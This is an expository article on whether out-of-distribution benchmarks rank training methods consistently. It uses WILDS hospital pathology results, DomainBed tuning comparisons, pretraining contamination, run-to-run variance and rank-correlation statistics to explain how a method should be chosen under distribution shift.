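# Whether out-of-distribution benchmarks agree well enough to guide the choice of method

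## What is being chosen and what a benchmark should tell the person choosing

When a machine-learning model is used on examples that differ systematically from its training data, its accuracy usually falls. This difference is called distribution shift, and researchers have proposed many training methods to limit the loss of accuracy. They compare these methods on out-of-distribution (OOD) benchmarks, where the test examples come from a different distribution than the training examples. In-distribution (ID) test examples come from the same distribution as the training examples. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) defines a benchmark as a dataset paired with a metric for ranking methods, so the same images scored with two metrics make two benchmarks. Results from different benchmarks often conflict, which makes it hard to use them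 to choose a method.

Suppose a hospital group wants a model that finds tumour tissue in microscope images of lymph nodes. It has labelled images from four hospitals and will use the model in a fifth. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested almost exactly this situation in *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets with real-world shifts. They took about 450,000 small image patches from five Dutch hospitals, trained models on data from three, tuned them on the fourth and tested them on the fifth. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, of four training methods over ten runs.

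| Method | Fourth hospital | Fifth hospital |
|---|---|---|
| ERM (ordinary training) | 84.9 | 70.3 |
| GroupDRO | 85.5 | 68.4 |
| IRM | 86.2 | 64.2 |
| CORAL | 86.2 | 59.5 |

The order on the fifth hospital is the reverse of the order on the fourth, but the order on the fifth is more reliable. Accuracy varied a lot between runs that differed only in their random seed. The 10.8-point gap between ERM and CORAL on the fifth hospital is more than three times what such variation would typically produce, while the 1.3-point gap on the fourth is about what one would expect from chance.

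Other papers report different best methods for the same fifth hospital. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (2021), the sequel to *WILDS*, also let methods learn from that hospital's unlabelled images. SwAV, which pretrains on unlabelled images, reached 91.4%, ERM with altered copies of the training images reached 82.0%, and DANN reached 68.4%. Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021) compared 19 methods in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* and found DANN among the best on this hospital data. They also found that randomly changing the colours of the training images reduced accuracy there, but the alterations that raised ERM from 70.8% to 82.0% in the *WILDS* sequel included colour changes.

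More recent results still conflict. *Discrepancy Minimization Improves Cross-Hospital Robustness in Digital Pathology* (Vardi, Schonberger and colleagues, 2026) tested Macenko normalization, a standard technique that recolours images from a new hospital to match the training images. With two current pathology models, it lowered scores by 2.7 and 3.9 points on patches of lung tissue but raised them by 1.9 and 4.3 points on kidney tissue.

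### Kinds of distribution shift

It helps to describe each example by its input *x* (the image), its label *y* (tumour or not) and an attribute *a* (such as the hospital, the scanner or the patient's age group). Wiles and colleagues assume that the way labels and attributes produce images stays fixed, and that only the frequencies of their combinations change:

*p*(*x*, *y*, *a*) = *p*(*x* | *y*, *a*) · *p*(*y*, *a*)

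On this view, the common kinds of shift are different changes to the last term.

- Covariate shift: the mix of inputs changes, but the right answer for any given input does not. A group trains on slides from mostly older patients and then serves younger ones.
- Label shift: the classes change in frequency. Half of the training patches contain tumour, but only one in fifty does in the clinic.
- Spurious correlation: an attribute goes with the label in the training data but not in use. Chest X-ray classifiers, in an example that Bell and colleagues cite, relied on physical features of the scanner and failed at new hospitals.
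- Unseen domains: an attribute takes a value that never occurred in training, such as a fifth hospital with its own staining procedure.

Jiang and Teney (2024), in *OOD-Chameleon*, quantify some of these. With two classes and two attribute values, they measure spurious correlation as the share of training examples in which class and attribute agree, so 0.5 means no correlation. If 900 of 1,000 training slides are either tumour slides from scanner A or healthy slides from scanner B, the share is 0.9. A model that uses only the scanner to predict the diagnosis gets 90% of the training slides right, but 50% wherever scanner and diagnosis are unrelated.

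Real cases mix these kinds of shift. The hospital group faces an unseen domain, but its fifth hospital may also see more advanced cancers, which adds a label shift. A low score in a new place also does not prove that shift is the cause, because the images there might be harder. Koh and colleagues checked this by moving one of the fifth hospital's ten slides into the training data. ERM's accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, so unfamiliarity caused much of the loss.

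### Two tasks that share a name

Researchers use "OOD" both for the task of making a model work well beyond its training distribution and for the task of making it recognize when it does not know. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) treats these tasks in separate chapters.

A darker stain doesn't change whether a slide contains tumour, and the group wants the right answer. If someone sends a kidney slide to the lymph-node model by mistake, no answer from the model is useful, and the group wants a warning. Training methods are meant to provide the right answer, and detectors the warning. A detector that flagged every slide from the fifth hospital would be correct about where the slides came from, but it would leave the group with no usable model. Evidence that a method does well at one task is therefore not evidence about the other.

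### The methods

The baseline is empirical risk minimization (ERM), ordinary training that makes the average error on the training examples as small as possible. Most alternatives change either what the training minimizes or what data it uses:

- Reweighting and resampling give more weight to examples from rare groups, or draw them more often. A group is the set of examples that share a class and an attribute, such as tumour slides from scanner B.
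- GroupDRO (group distributionally robust optimization) minimizes the error on whichever group has the highest error.
- Invariance methods penalize internal features that behave differently across domains. CORAL compares the features' means and covariances, and IRM (invariant risk minimization) penalizes features for which each domain would need a different final classifier. DANN (domain-adversarial neural network) trains a second classifier to guess the domain from the features, and penalizes the model when the guesses succeed.
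- Augmentation adds altered copies of the training images, for example with different colours or blur.
- Pretraining starts from a model that has already learned from another, usually larger, collection of data.

Detectors compute a score for each input, such as the probability the model assigns to its top answer or the distance to the nearest training examples, and reject inputs on the wrong side of a threshold.

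Each family of methods rests on an assumption about what will change. Reweighting can help when a group is rare in the training data, but a hospital absent from that data has no examples to reweight. The *WILDS* results fit this. GroupDRO beat ERM by 14 points on a dataset of online comments, where every test group also appears in training, but scored below ERM on the other nine datasets, all of which involve new domains.

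### The metrics

Average accuracy is the share of all test examples that a model gets right. Worst-group accuracy is its accuracy on the group where it does worst. The difference can be large. Koh and colleagues report that ERM's accuracy in spotting toxic online comments is 92.2% on average and 56.0% for the worst demographic group.

Worst-group accuracy has a useful property. If group *g* makes up a share *q*<sub>*g*</sub> of the cases in use, and the model's accuracy on that group is *A*<sub>*g*</sub>, then

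average accuracy in use = Σ *q*<sub>*g*</sub> *A*<sub>*g*</sub> ≥ min *A*<sub>*g*</sub>.

So the worst-group figure is a lower bound on performance for any future mix of the same groups. That bound is no longer guaranteed if the examples within a group change or a new group appears, such as a fifth hospital.

Two metrics are standard for detectors. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a detector gives a random ID input a higher familiarity score than a random OOD input; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that a detector wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. If a detector accepts 950 of 1,000 lymph-node slides and 300 of 1,000 slides of other tissue, its FPR95 is 30%. Because AUROC covers all thresholds and FPR95 only one, the two metrics can rank the same detectors differently.

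AUROC also appears in work on training methods, where it measures how well a model separates two classes. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026) used it to compare twelve large pathology models with older networks. They grouped similar images and held out whole groups for testing, so that the test images were unlike the training images. The newer models held up better, but every model lost performance. The average loss in AUROC ranged from 0.02 on one dataset to 0.23 on another, though part of the larger loss arises because some patients appear in both the training and test sets of that dataset's ordinary split.

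### Why regret matters more than rank

A ranking does not show how much a wrong choice costs. Regret does. In a given setting, meaning one combination of dataset, shift, model and amount of data, it is the score of the best available method minus the score of the method chosen:

regret = max<sub>*m*</sub> *A*<sub>*m*</sub> − *A*<sub>chosen</sub>

A comparison of ranks counts every reversal between two methods equally, however large the difference in accuracy. If two methods score 80.0% and 79.8% on one dataset and swap places on the next with the same gap, someone who picks the wrong one loses 0.2 points, which is negligible in practice. The hospital group that chose CORAL because it did well on the fourth hospital gets 59.5% on the fifth, where ERM would have given 70.3%, a regret of 10.8 points.

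Near-ties between methods are common enough to matter. In a pathology comparison of 28 methods, *Domain Generalization in Computational Pathology* (2023) reports F1 scores (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of 76.0%, 75.7% and 75.2% for the top three. Picking the third instead of the first would lower the F1 score by only 0.8 points. Jiang and Teney count any method as suitable if its worst-group error is within five percentage points of the best. A method that always finishes half a point behind the winner is a very good choice, even though it never ranks first.

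Regret depends on which methods are on the list. Among the four methods in the first *WILDS* table, plain ERM has zero regret on the fifth hospital. In the later table it scored 70.8% against 91.4% for SwAV, a regret of 20.6 points. The larger figure applies to the hospital group only if it can collect unlabelled images from its fifth hospital before training. A method with low regret may still be too inaccurate to use, since regret only compares it with the other methods on the list.

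### What the no-free-lunch theorem does and does not rule out

The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published in the 1990s, can look like a proof that general advice about methods is impossible. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, illustrate it with a bowl of oatmeal that is either tasty or not on each of three mornings. A learning algorithm is any rule that predicts each morning's result from the earlier ones. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible rules. Each rule makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in the last. Averaged over all eight histories, every rule is therefore wrong half the time, including the rule that always predicts the opposite of the pattern so far.

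This result depends on weighting all histories equally. Whatever happened on the first two mornings, the third is tasty in exactly half of the remaining histories, so equal weighting assumes that the past carries no information about the future. Nobody could learn anything in such a world. Sterkenburg and Grünwald see no reason to grant that assumption. They keep the weaker claim that for any algorithm that works from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another algorithm does well. This rules out an algorithm that is best in every situation, but still allows good advice about the situations people actually meet.

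Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, argues that an algorithm does well to the extent that it fits the problems it is applied to. He does not claim that real problems are uniformly distributed, but he points out that observing that they are not doesn't identify which algorithm to use. He applies this argument even to choosing whichever algorithm scores best on held-out data, which is also how people use benchmarks. Justifying that practice therefore requires some fact about the world in addition to logic.

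Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that real problems share a good deal of structure. They show that labels in real datasets can be compressed far more than random labels could be, and that networks designed for images also generalize on tabular data with no spatial structure. Their argument is about learning tasks in general, though, and they distinguish it from the failure of a trained model on OOD samples. It removes the no free lunch theorem as an objection to benchmark advice, but only measurements can show whether one hospital's shift resembles another's closely enough for a ranking to carry over.

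### Three demands on a benchmark

People want three different things from a benchmark and often treat them as one.

The most modest claim a benchmark can support is a ranking of the tested methods on the tested data. This requires tuning the methods equally and repeating the runs enough times to separate real differences from chance. The fifth-hospital results in *WILDS* support such a ranking of ERM and CORAL, as Koh and colleagues trained them.

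Predicting the ranking on a new dataset is harder. More runs on the same hospital do not help, because the uncertainty is now about how rankings differ between hospitals, and each hospital counts as roughly one observation. In *WILDS*, the fourth hospital's ranking would have predicted the fifth's poorly. That is only one pair of hospitals, and Koh and colleagues picked the fifth because its images looked the most distinctive. They still warn that testing at a single new hospital may not be enough.

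Third, a benchmark should report the conditions under which each method wins, because an overall ranking can hide them. In the patch-level results from Vardi and colleagues, Macenko normalization hurts on lung and helps on kidney, but averaged over all four results, its effect is a loss of less than 0.1 points, which suggests that it hardly matters. These results do not establish that the organ causes the difference, since the kidney data came from three hospitals and the lung data from six, and the kidney task was easier to begin with. The gain on kidney also disappeared when the same researchers classified whole slides instead of patches.

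This kind of advice needs experiments that change one condition at a time, as Wiles and colleagues did when they created different shifts within the same datasets and varied the amount of data and label error. It also needs conditions that a user can check in advance. The hospital group can count its training slides. If the fifth hospital sends a few images, the group can also compare the stains, but it cannot directly count how many of those images contain tumour without labels for them.

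## Making the comparison fair before reading the ranking

It helps to check that a ranking comes from the methods themselves before asking whether it carries over to a new dataset. The top-ranked method may have had a larger network, more tuning, pretraining that covered the test data, or a lucky random seed. When methods differ by only a point or two, any of these can change their order.

### DomainBed

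Domain generalization is the task of training on several domains and doing well on one the model has never seen, like the fifth hospital. By 2020 researchers had published dozens of methods for it. Their papers used different networks, datasets and ways of choosing hyperparameters, which are settings that training does not learn, such as the learning rate or the weight of a penalty. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a testbed for running the methods under the same conditions.

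The first version included nine algorithms: ERM, GroupDRO, IRM, CORAL, DANN, Mixup, MLDG, MMD and C-DANN. Mixup trains on blends of images from different domains, MLDG trains models to generalize from some training domains to others, and MMD and C-DANN make features more similar across domains. Of the seven datasets, Rotated MNIST and Colored MNIST alter handwritten digits. PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet mix photographs with drawings and other styles, VLCS combines four photograph collections, and Terra Incognita contains wildlife photographs from different camera locations. Models were tested on each domain in turn after training on the dataset's other domains.

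Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz gave every method the same tuning budget. For each test domain, they used random search to draw 20 hyperparameter settings and chose the best using one of three selection criteria. They ran the whole study three times, with new settings, initial weights and data splits each time, training 45,900 networks in total. The table gives average test accuracy over the seven datasets, in percent.

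| Method | Training-domain validation | Leave-one-domain-out | Test-domain validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 |
| GroupDRO | 65.5 | 61.8 | 68.4 |
| Mixup | 67.1 | 63.6 | 69.0 |
| MLDG | 66.8 | 64.2 | 69.1 |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 63.9 | 69.1 |
| MMD | 66.8 | 64.7 | 69.4 |
| DANN | 66.4 | 61.2 | 68.2 |
| C-DANN | 66.1 | 61.1 | 68.7 |

No method beats ERM by more than a point in any column. ERM also beat the best earlier results that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found in the literature, for example 85.7% against 84.5% on PACS and 67.5% against 65.5% on Office-Home. They suspect this was due to a larger network, stronger augmentation and careful tuning. If so, some older gains over ERM may have come from comparing new methods with a weak version of it.

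They do not rule out that specialised methods can beat ERM. Some might improve with the same techniques, and larger studies have since found real gains. A tie may also mean that ERM never failed on the dataset.

### Why the selection criterion changes the order

The columns of the table differ only in how the researchers chose among hyperparameter settings. IRM is eighth in the first column and second in the last, while ERM falls from third to sixth. For the hospital group, the three criteria would work as follows:

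- Training-domain validation: set aside a fifth of the slides from each of the four hospitals, and choose the setting with the highest accuracy on them. This assumes that the fifth hospital resembles the first four.
- Leave-one-domain-out: for each setting, train four models, each without one of the hospitals, and test each model on the hospital it missed. Choose the setting with the best average, then retrain on all four. This assumes that the fifth hospital differs from the others about as much as they differ from each other. It also takes more training, and each trial model learns from only three hospitals.
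- Test-domain validation, or oracle selection: choose the setting that does best on labelled slides from the fifth hospital.

Oracle selection raises scores more for some methods than for others. Suppose that one method's search produces 20 models whose true accuracy at the fifth hospital is roughly normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point, and that results at the other hospitals don't help identify the best ones. Choosing the best of the 20 then gains about 1.9 points over choosing at random. For a method whose models vary three times as much, the gain is about 5.6 points. Oracle selection therefore favours methods that are sensitive to their settings, although that sensitivity is a drawback for anyone who must choose settings without test labels.

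On Colored MNIST, oracle selection raised IRM's accuracy from 51.8% to 70.2%, but ERM's only from 52.0% to 58.5%. The link between colour and label changes from domain to domain. A setting that makes the model ignore colour can lower accuracy on the training domains, so selection based only on those domains will tend to reject it. Without Colored MNIST, IRM's oracle average would be 1.8 points below ERM's instead of 0.3 above it.

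Mixing selection criteria is worse. Comparing MMD's oracle result (69.4) with ERM's training-domain result (67.0) would show a gain of 2.4 points for MMD, but MMD is 0.2 points behind ERM when both use training-domain validation.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider oracle selection a valid way to benchmark, and they recommend that anyone who proposes a method also specify how to choose its settings. If the hospital group has labelled slides from the fifth hospital, it can use them for tuning, but it could also train on them. It should then compare methods that are allowed to do both.

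Test data can also influence a comparison less visibly, for instance when researchers narrow the search range after seeing test results. In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) suggest testing each trained model on several new domains, because it is harder to find a setting that happens to suit them all. In four experiments, oracle selection on a single test domain added 0.07 to 1.26 points over ERM-style training-domain validation. Requiring one setting for three test domains cut that gain by 35% to 79%.

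### The same test on multimodal data

*Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeats the exercise for models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. Its benchmark, MMDG-Bench, compares ERM with eight specialised methods on six datasets. All methods share the same data splits, optimizers and backbones (the networks that turn raw inputs into features). For each method, the researchers tried the default settings and ten random ones, chose the best using training-domain validation, and retrained it with two more seeds. They trained 7,402 networks in total.

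The table shows how far the best specialised method finished ahead of ERM, in accuracy. The first two rows use video and sound.

| Task | ERM | Best specialised method | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions by humans, animals and cartoon figures (HAC) | 68.9 | MOOSA, 71.0 | 2.0 |
| Actions in different kitchens (EPIC-Kitchens) | 59.8 | MBCD, 64.9 | 5.1 |
| Motor faults at different speeds (HUST) | 69.9 | MOOSA, 78.2 | 8.3 |
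| Sentiment across three datasets | 65.6 | MOOSA, 66.6 | 1.0 |

Dong and colleagues call the remaining gains marginal. That description fits the results on HAC and sentiment, but not on motor faults. On HAC, the standard deviation across seeds was 1.6 points for ERM and 1.3 for MOOSA, so a 2-point lead is weak evidence. Results would have to vary far more between seeds on the motor data to explain a lead of 8.3 points.

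No single method has all the large leads, though. MBCD came first on EPIC-Kitchens and last on motor faults. The leads also depend on the backbone. When Dong and colleagues retested ERM and four of the specialised methods with newer transformer backbones, the largest lead over ERM was 0.7 points on EPIC-Kitchens and 1.5 on HAC. MOOSA had beaten ERM on both datasets with the original backbones, but scored below it on both with the newer ones. Someone who plans to use a different backbone therefore has less reason to trust a benchmark's ranking.

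### Pretrained weights that already cover the test domain

Most of these comparisons start from pretrained weights. If the pretraining data included images like those in the test domain, that domain is not really new to the model. A method can then score well by preserving what the model learned in pretraining, without learning much from the training domains that generalizes.

Yu and colleagues looked for this by training the same pretrained network in two ways. One updated only the last layer, which keeps the pretrained features unchanged, and the other updated the whole network. Updating the whole network should usually score higher because more of the network can learn from the training domains, but on Office-Home it reached 65.5%, against 67.9% for last-layer training. The network had been pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and several Office-Home domains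 look similar to those photographs. On the sketches in PACS, which look very different from them, training the whole network reached 77.1%, against 45.9% for last-layer training.

They recommend starting from self-supervised weights, which are pretrained on unlabeled images. With these, last-layer training lost its advantage on Office-Home, and the ranking of ten methods changed. RSC, which suppresses the features a model relies on most, rose from seventh to second. Fishr, which matches the variation of gradients across domains, fell from third to eighth with one set of self-supervised weights and to sixth with another. SWAD, which averages a model's weights over training, stayed first.

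The new rankings were also closer to those from models without pretraining, with rank correlations of 0.58 and 0.60, against 0.26 for the ranking from the usual ImageNet weights. These correlations are based on only ten methods. Some of the rank changes also mean little, since second and sixth place were only about 0.2 points apart with the second set of self-supervised weights. The new protocol also used more test domains on two datasets, so the weights may not explain every change.

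Models pretrained on web data make the problem harder to see. CLIP learns to match images with their captions, and its good results on sketches and paintings looked like generalization from photographs. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways this impression could be false. The training data may contain copies or near-copies of test images (sample contamination) or other images in the same style (domain contamination).

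An earlier study removed near-copies from CLIP's training data and found that it still did well. But Mayilvahanan and colleagues estimate that at least 11 million drawings, paintings and similar images remained. They therefore built a classifier to find 57 million images that were almost certainly photographs, and trained one CLIP model on those alone and another on 57 million random images from the same web collection. On test sets of drawings and paintings, the photograph-only model scored 17.8% and the random-image model 39.6%. The photograph-only model did slightly better on photographs, at 39.7% against 37.0%, so poor training in general does not explain its lower score on drawings and paintings.

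This shows that pretraining data can inflate a score, but not whether it changes the ranking of training methods. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) tested that more directly. They measured how closely CLIP matched each image in five DomainBed datasets to its correct label before any further training, then scored methods separately on the well-matched and poorly matched images.

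On the full datasets, a method called CLIPood scored 78.1%, compared with 77.7% for MIRO + MPA (a combination of older methods) and 65.5% for ERM. On the poorly matched images, the three scored 57.1%, 57.2% and 47.0%. CLIPood's small lead over MIRO + MPA disappeared, but most of its lead over ERM remained.

CLIP scored 71.5% on the full datasets with no further training, and ERM lowered that score by 6 points. Much of the specialised methods' advantage over ERM on the full datasets may therefore come from avoiding this drop. On the poorly matched images, however, CLIPood also beat the original CLIP by 9 points, which suggests that it learned something useful from the training domains. We should expect some improvement on these images, since they were selected because CLIP started badly on them. Teterwak and colleagues also used the settings each method's inventors recommend instead of running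 an equal search for every method, so tuning may explain part of the differences.

Whether contamination makes a comparison unfair depends on the claim. It undermines a claim that a method generalizes well from its training domains. It matters less to a hospital group that will start from the same pretrained model and whose slides resemble its pretraining data, because the group needs to preserve what the model learned in pretraining. The choice of pretrained model may also matter more than the choice of training method. In MMDG-Bench, one version of CLIP scored 91.1% on HAC without any training on the task, while the best trained method using video and sound scored 71.0%. But on EPIC-Kitchens, the best of five such general-purpose models scored 39.7%, well below ERM.

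### How much of a lead is noise

Even under equal conditions, repeating an experiment gives different numbers. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) measured where the differences come from on five tasks involving images, text and molecules. They varied one source of randomness at a time, usually 200 times. Resampling the data caused the most variance. Changing the initial weights generally caused less than half as much, and repeating the hyperparameter search caused about as much as changing the initial weights.

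Three seeds on one fixed data split leave out the largest source of noise, and adding more seeds does not fix this. Even in the best of the five tasks, varying only the initial weights was never more informative than two complete repeats of the experiment, no matter how many seeds were used. Varying the splits and other random choices as well helped a great deal without extra computation.

If methods A and B have standard deviations σ<sub>A</sub> and σ<sub>B</sub> between independent runs, and each has *k* runs, a difference in their averages should exceed

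1.645 · √((σ<sub>A</sub>² + σ<sub>B</sub>²) / *k*)

before one concludes that A is better. When the two methods are equally good, chance produces a larger lead for A about 5% of the time.

Running both methods on the same splits makes the test more sensitive. A difficult split lowers both scores, and the effect largely cancels when one subtracts them split by split. If ρ is the correlation between the two methods' scores, the variance of the difference is

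σ<sub>A</sub>² + σ<sub>B</sub>² − 2ρσ<sub>A</sub>σ<sub>B</sub>.

Bouthillier and colleagues also suggest counting how often A beats B in such pairs. They would call A better if the confidence interval for that share has its lower end above 50% and its upper end above 75%. In their simulations, this rule missed about 30% of real improvements, while comparing single runs missed about 75%. The false alarm rates were about 5% for the rule and about 10% for single runs.

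Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation*, estimate a related quantity, the probability that one method is better than another on average. They tested methods that predict a number and its uncertainty. Their tests had no distribution shift, but the statistics apply equally to OOD results. For each dataset and amount of training data, they drew 50 training sets and fitted a statistical model to the scores. The model gives each method its own average and noise level, and accounts for some training sets being harder for all methods. The table shows the probability that Monte Carlo dropout, which averages a network's predictions as parts of it are randomly switched off, beats a deep ensemble, which combines several separately trained networks.

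| Training examples | Energy | Concrete | Yacht | Kin8nm (robot arm) | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.13 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 200 | 0.02 | 0.45 | – | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 500 | – | 0.95 | – | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Some of the disagreement here is real. On the energy data, dropout is almost certainly better with 50 examples and the ensemble with 200. On the concrete data with 200 examples, one method would still rank first by point estimate, although the probability of 0.45 supports neither.

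A probability near 1 does not mean that the next experiment will show the same winner. Zhan and colleagues therefore calculate the smallest true difference that a new experiment would show in the right direction with 80% probability:

smallest detectable difference = 0.84 · √(Var(μ<sub>A</sub> − μ<sub>B</sub>) + σ<sub>A</sub>² + σ<sub>B</sub>²)

The first term under the root is the remaining uncertainty about the difference between the two averages μ<sub>A</sub> and μ<sub>B</sub>. The other two are the noise in one new run of each method. On the synthetic data with 50 examples, this threshold was 0.021 on the error measure used, while the observed difference was 0.015. Dropout was almost certainly better on average, but it would come out ahead in only 72% of new experiments.

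### A 0.5-point lead over three seeds

DomainBed contains a typical close result. On VLCS, with training-domain validation, DANN scored 78.7% and C-DANN 78.2%. These are averages over three repeats with new random seeds, and their standard errors are 0.3 and 0.4 points. Treating the runs as independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5.

The lead is therefore as large as its standard error. With only three repeats per method, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.9 to 1.9 points, which includes a clear win for either method. Even if the methods shared splits and their scores had a correlation of 0.8, the interval would run from about −0.5 to 1.5, so the order would still be uncertain. With oracle selection, the order reversed, with DANN at 80.1% and C-DANN at 80.2%.

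If the true difference is 0.5 points and the noise is as large as these standard errors imply, each method would need about 19 independent repeats for the difference to have an 80% chance of passing the 5% test above. In DomainBed, one repeat means a new 20-trial search for every test domain.

Ranks are even less certain, because each one depends on several differences. Counting the rivals that are clearly better than a method and those that are clearly worse gives a simple range for its rank. C-DANN is second of nine on VLCS, but the 95% interval for its difference from each of the other eight methods includes zero, so the data are compatible with any rank from first to ninth. Correcting for the number of comparisons would make the test stricter. Without it, about two of the 36 pairs would look different at the 5% level even if all nine methods were equally good.

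The top and bottom of a ranking can be steadier than the middle. On HAC, Dong and colleagues ranked the nine methods for each of three seeds. SimMMDG and MOOSA took the first two places every time and NEL was always last, while GMP came eighth, seventh and fifth. These results support choosing either SimMMDG or MOOSA over NEL, but they don't establish which of those two is better.

### Whether equal tuning budgets favour simple methods

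Equal tuning budgets may favor methods with few settings. ERM has few, whereas IRM adds the weight of its penalty and DANN adds the settings of a second classifier. Suppose a method works well only if one setting falls in the best tenth of its range. Twenty random trials have an 88% chance of finding such a value. If a second setting must independently fall in the best tenth of its own range, the chance drops to 18%. When a more complex method ties with ERM, the search may therefore have missed that method's good settings.

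Dong and colleagues reply that the limits cannot explain the small gains over ERM because they apply to every method, including ERM. But the limits don't affect all methods equally, because the same number of trials covers a larger search space less well. Their protocol reduces this problem by including each method's default settings, which give a complex method a reasonable starting point. Large gains were also still possible under these limits, since MOOSA, which adds several extra training tasks, beat ERM by 8.3 points on motor faults.

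DomainBed also offers some evidence on whether training-domain validation missed excellent settings among the 20 trials, since oracle selection should have revealed them. It did reveal such settings for IRM on Colored MNIST, but the best lead over ERM under oracle selection, averaged over the seven datasets, was only 0.5 points. Settings that the search never tried could be better.

Users have limited budgets for training runs. A hospital group with the budget for 20 runs needs to know which method does best after 20, and a method whose advantage appears only after 200 is a poor choice for it. A group with the budget for 200 needs a different comparison. Benchmark designers can serve both by reporting the accuracy each method reaches after 5, 20 and 100 trials, using the same selection criterion throughout.

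## Measuring whether benchmarks rank training methods the same way

Researchers test whether a ranking of training methods holds on other data by running the same methods on several benchmarks and measuring how similar the resulting rankings are.

### Computing a rank correlation

Start with a table that has a row for each training method and a column for each benchmark. Every method needs a score on every benchmark, with the same tuning budget throughout. Then replace the scores in each column with ranks, and compare the columns two at a time. For *n* methods, Spearman's rank correlation is

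ρ = 1 − 6 Σ *d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *d* is the difference between a method's ranks on the two benchmarks. Identical orders give 1, opposite orders give −1, and unrelated orders give about 0. Tied methods each get the average of the ranks they share, and ρ is then the ordinary correlation between the two columns of ranks.

| Method | Rank on first benchmark | Rank on second benchmark | *d* | *d*² |
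|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | −3 | 9 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 5 | −1 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

The squared differences add up to 16, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 16) / (5 × 24) = 0.2. The two benchmarks barely agree, and the best method on the first comes fourth on the second.

Kendall's rank correlation is a common alternative that counts how many pairs of methods are in the same order on both benchmarks and how many are reversed. Here, six of the ten pairs are in the same order and four are reversed, which gives (6 − 4) / 10 = 0.2. The two measures usually differ somewhat, but Kendall's is easier to interpret. If someone picked two of these methods at random and chose the one that did better on the first benchmark, it would also do better on the second 60% of the time.

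Five methods are too few to show much about whether two benchmarks agree. The second benchmark could rank them in 120 orders, and 47 of those have a Spearman correlation of at least 0.2 with the first benchmark's ranking, so unrelated benchmarks would reach 0.2 by chance 39% of the time. Only five orders reach 0.9. With 20 methods, unrelated benchmarks would still produce correlations anywhere between about −0.45 and 0.45.

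Some studies instead use Pearson's correlation, which compares the scores themselves. It accounts for the size of the gaps between methods, but a single method with extreme scores can determine the result.

### How noise lowers the correlation

Two benchmarks that truly rank methods the same way will appear to disagree if their scores are noisy. How much they appear to disagree depends on each benchmark's reliability, which is the share of the variance between methods' scores that comes from real differences. If the true scores and the noise each have a standard deviation of 1 point, the reliability is 1² / (1² + 1²) = 0.5. One can estimate reliability by repeating the whole benchmark with new seeds and data splits and correlating the two sets of results.

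If the noise on two benchmarks is independent, the observed correlation is on average about

*r*<sub>observed</sub> = *r*<sub>true</sub> · √(*R*<sub>1</sub> · *R*<sub>2</sub>),

where *R*<sub>1</sub> and *R*<sub>2</sub> are the reliabilities. Two benchmarks with reliabilities of 0.5 would therefore show a correlation of only 0.5 even if they agreed perfectly. To correct for this, divide the observed correlation by the square root. An observed correlation of 0.3 with reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 becomes 0.3 / √0.3 = 0.55.

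The formula applies to Pearson's correlation and is only approximate for ranks. When reliabilities are low, the corrected value is very uncertain and can exceed 1, so running more repeats is better than relying on a large correction. The correction also moves negative correlations further from zero. Noise can hide agreement between benchmarks, but it doesn't systematically turn it into disagreement.

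A fixed test set adds noise that repeating an experiment with new seeds doesn't reveal. Setlur, Li and Smith (2021), in *Two Sides of Meta-Learning Evaluation*, measured this noise for meta-learning, where a model practises on many small tasks so that it can learn a new one from a few examples. Popular benchmarks build their test tasks from only 20 classes of images. Setlur and colleagues took two trained models whose accuracy differed by 0.5 points over 120 classes, and compared them on 100 random sets of 20 classes. The worse model scored higher on 15% of the sets, and on another 25% the better model led by over 1 point, at least twice the true difference. When they used 160 test classes in similar comparisons, the order never reversed.

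### Different shifts in the same data

When two datasets produce different rankings, it is hard to tell why, because datasets differ in many ways. Wiles and colleagues therefore created several shifts within each dataset. They used four simple datasets of objects with known attributes (dSprites, MPI3D, Shapes3D and SmallNORB) and two realistic ones, the hospital images of Camelyon17 and the wildlife photographs of iWildCam. In each, they chose one attribute as the label and another as a nuisance. In dSprites, for example, the model had to recognise a shape whatever its colour.

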